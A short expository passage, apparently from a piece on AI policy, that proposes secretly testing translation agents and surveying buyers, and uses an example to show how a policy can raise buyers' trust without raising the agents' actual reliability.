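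A regulator could measure both effects by secretly testing a random sample of translation agents before and after a policy takes effect, and asking buyers each time how reliable they think the agents are. If buyers' estimates rise from 75% to 90% while the agents' actual reliability stays at 75%, the policy has only raised trust. A company that requires at least 80% reliability will now hire agents it was right to reject.
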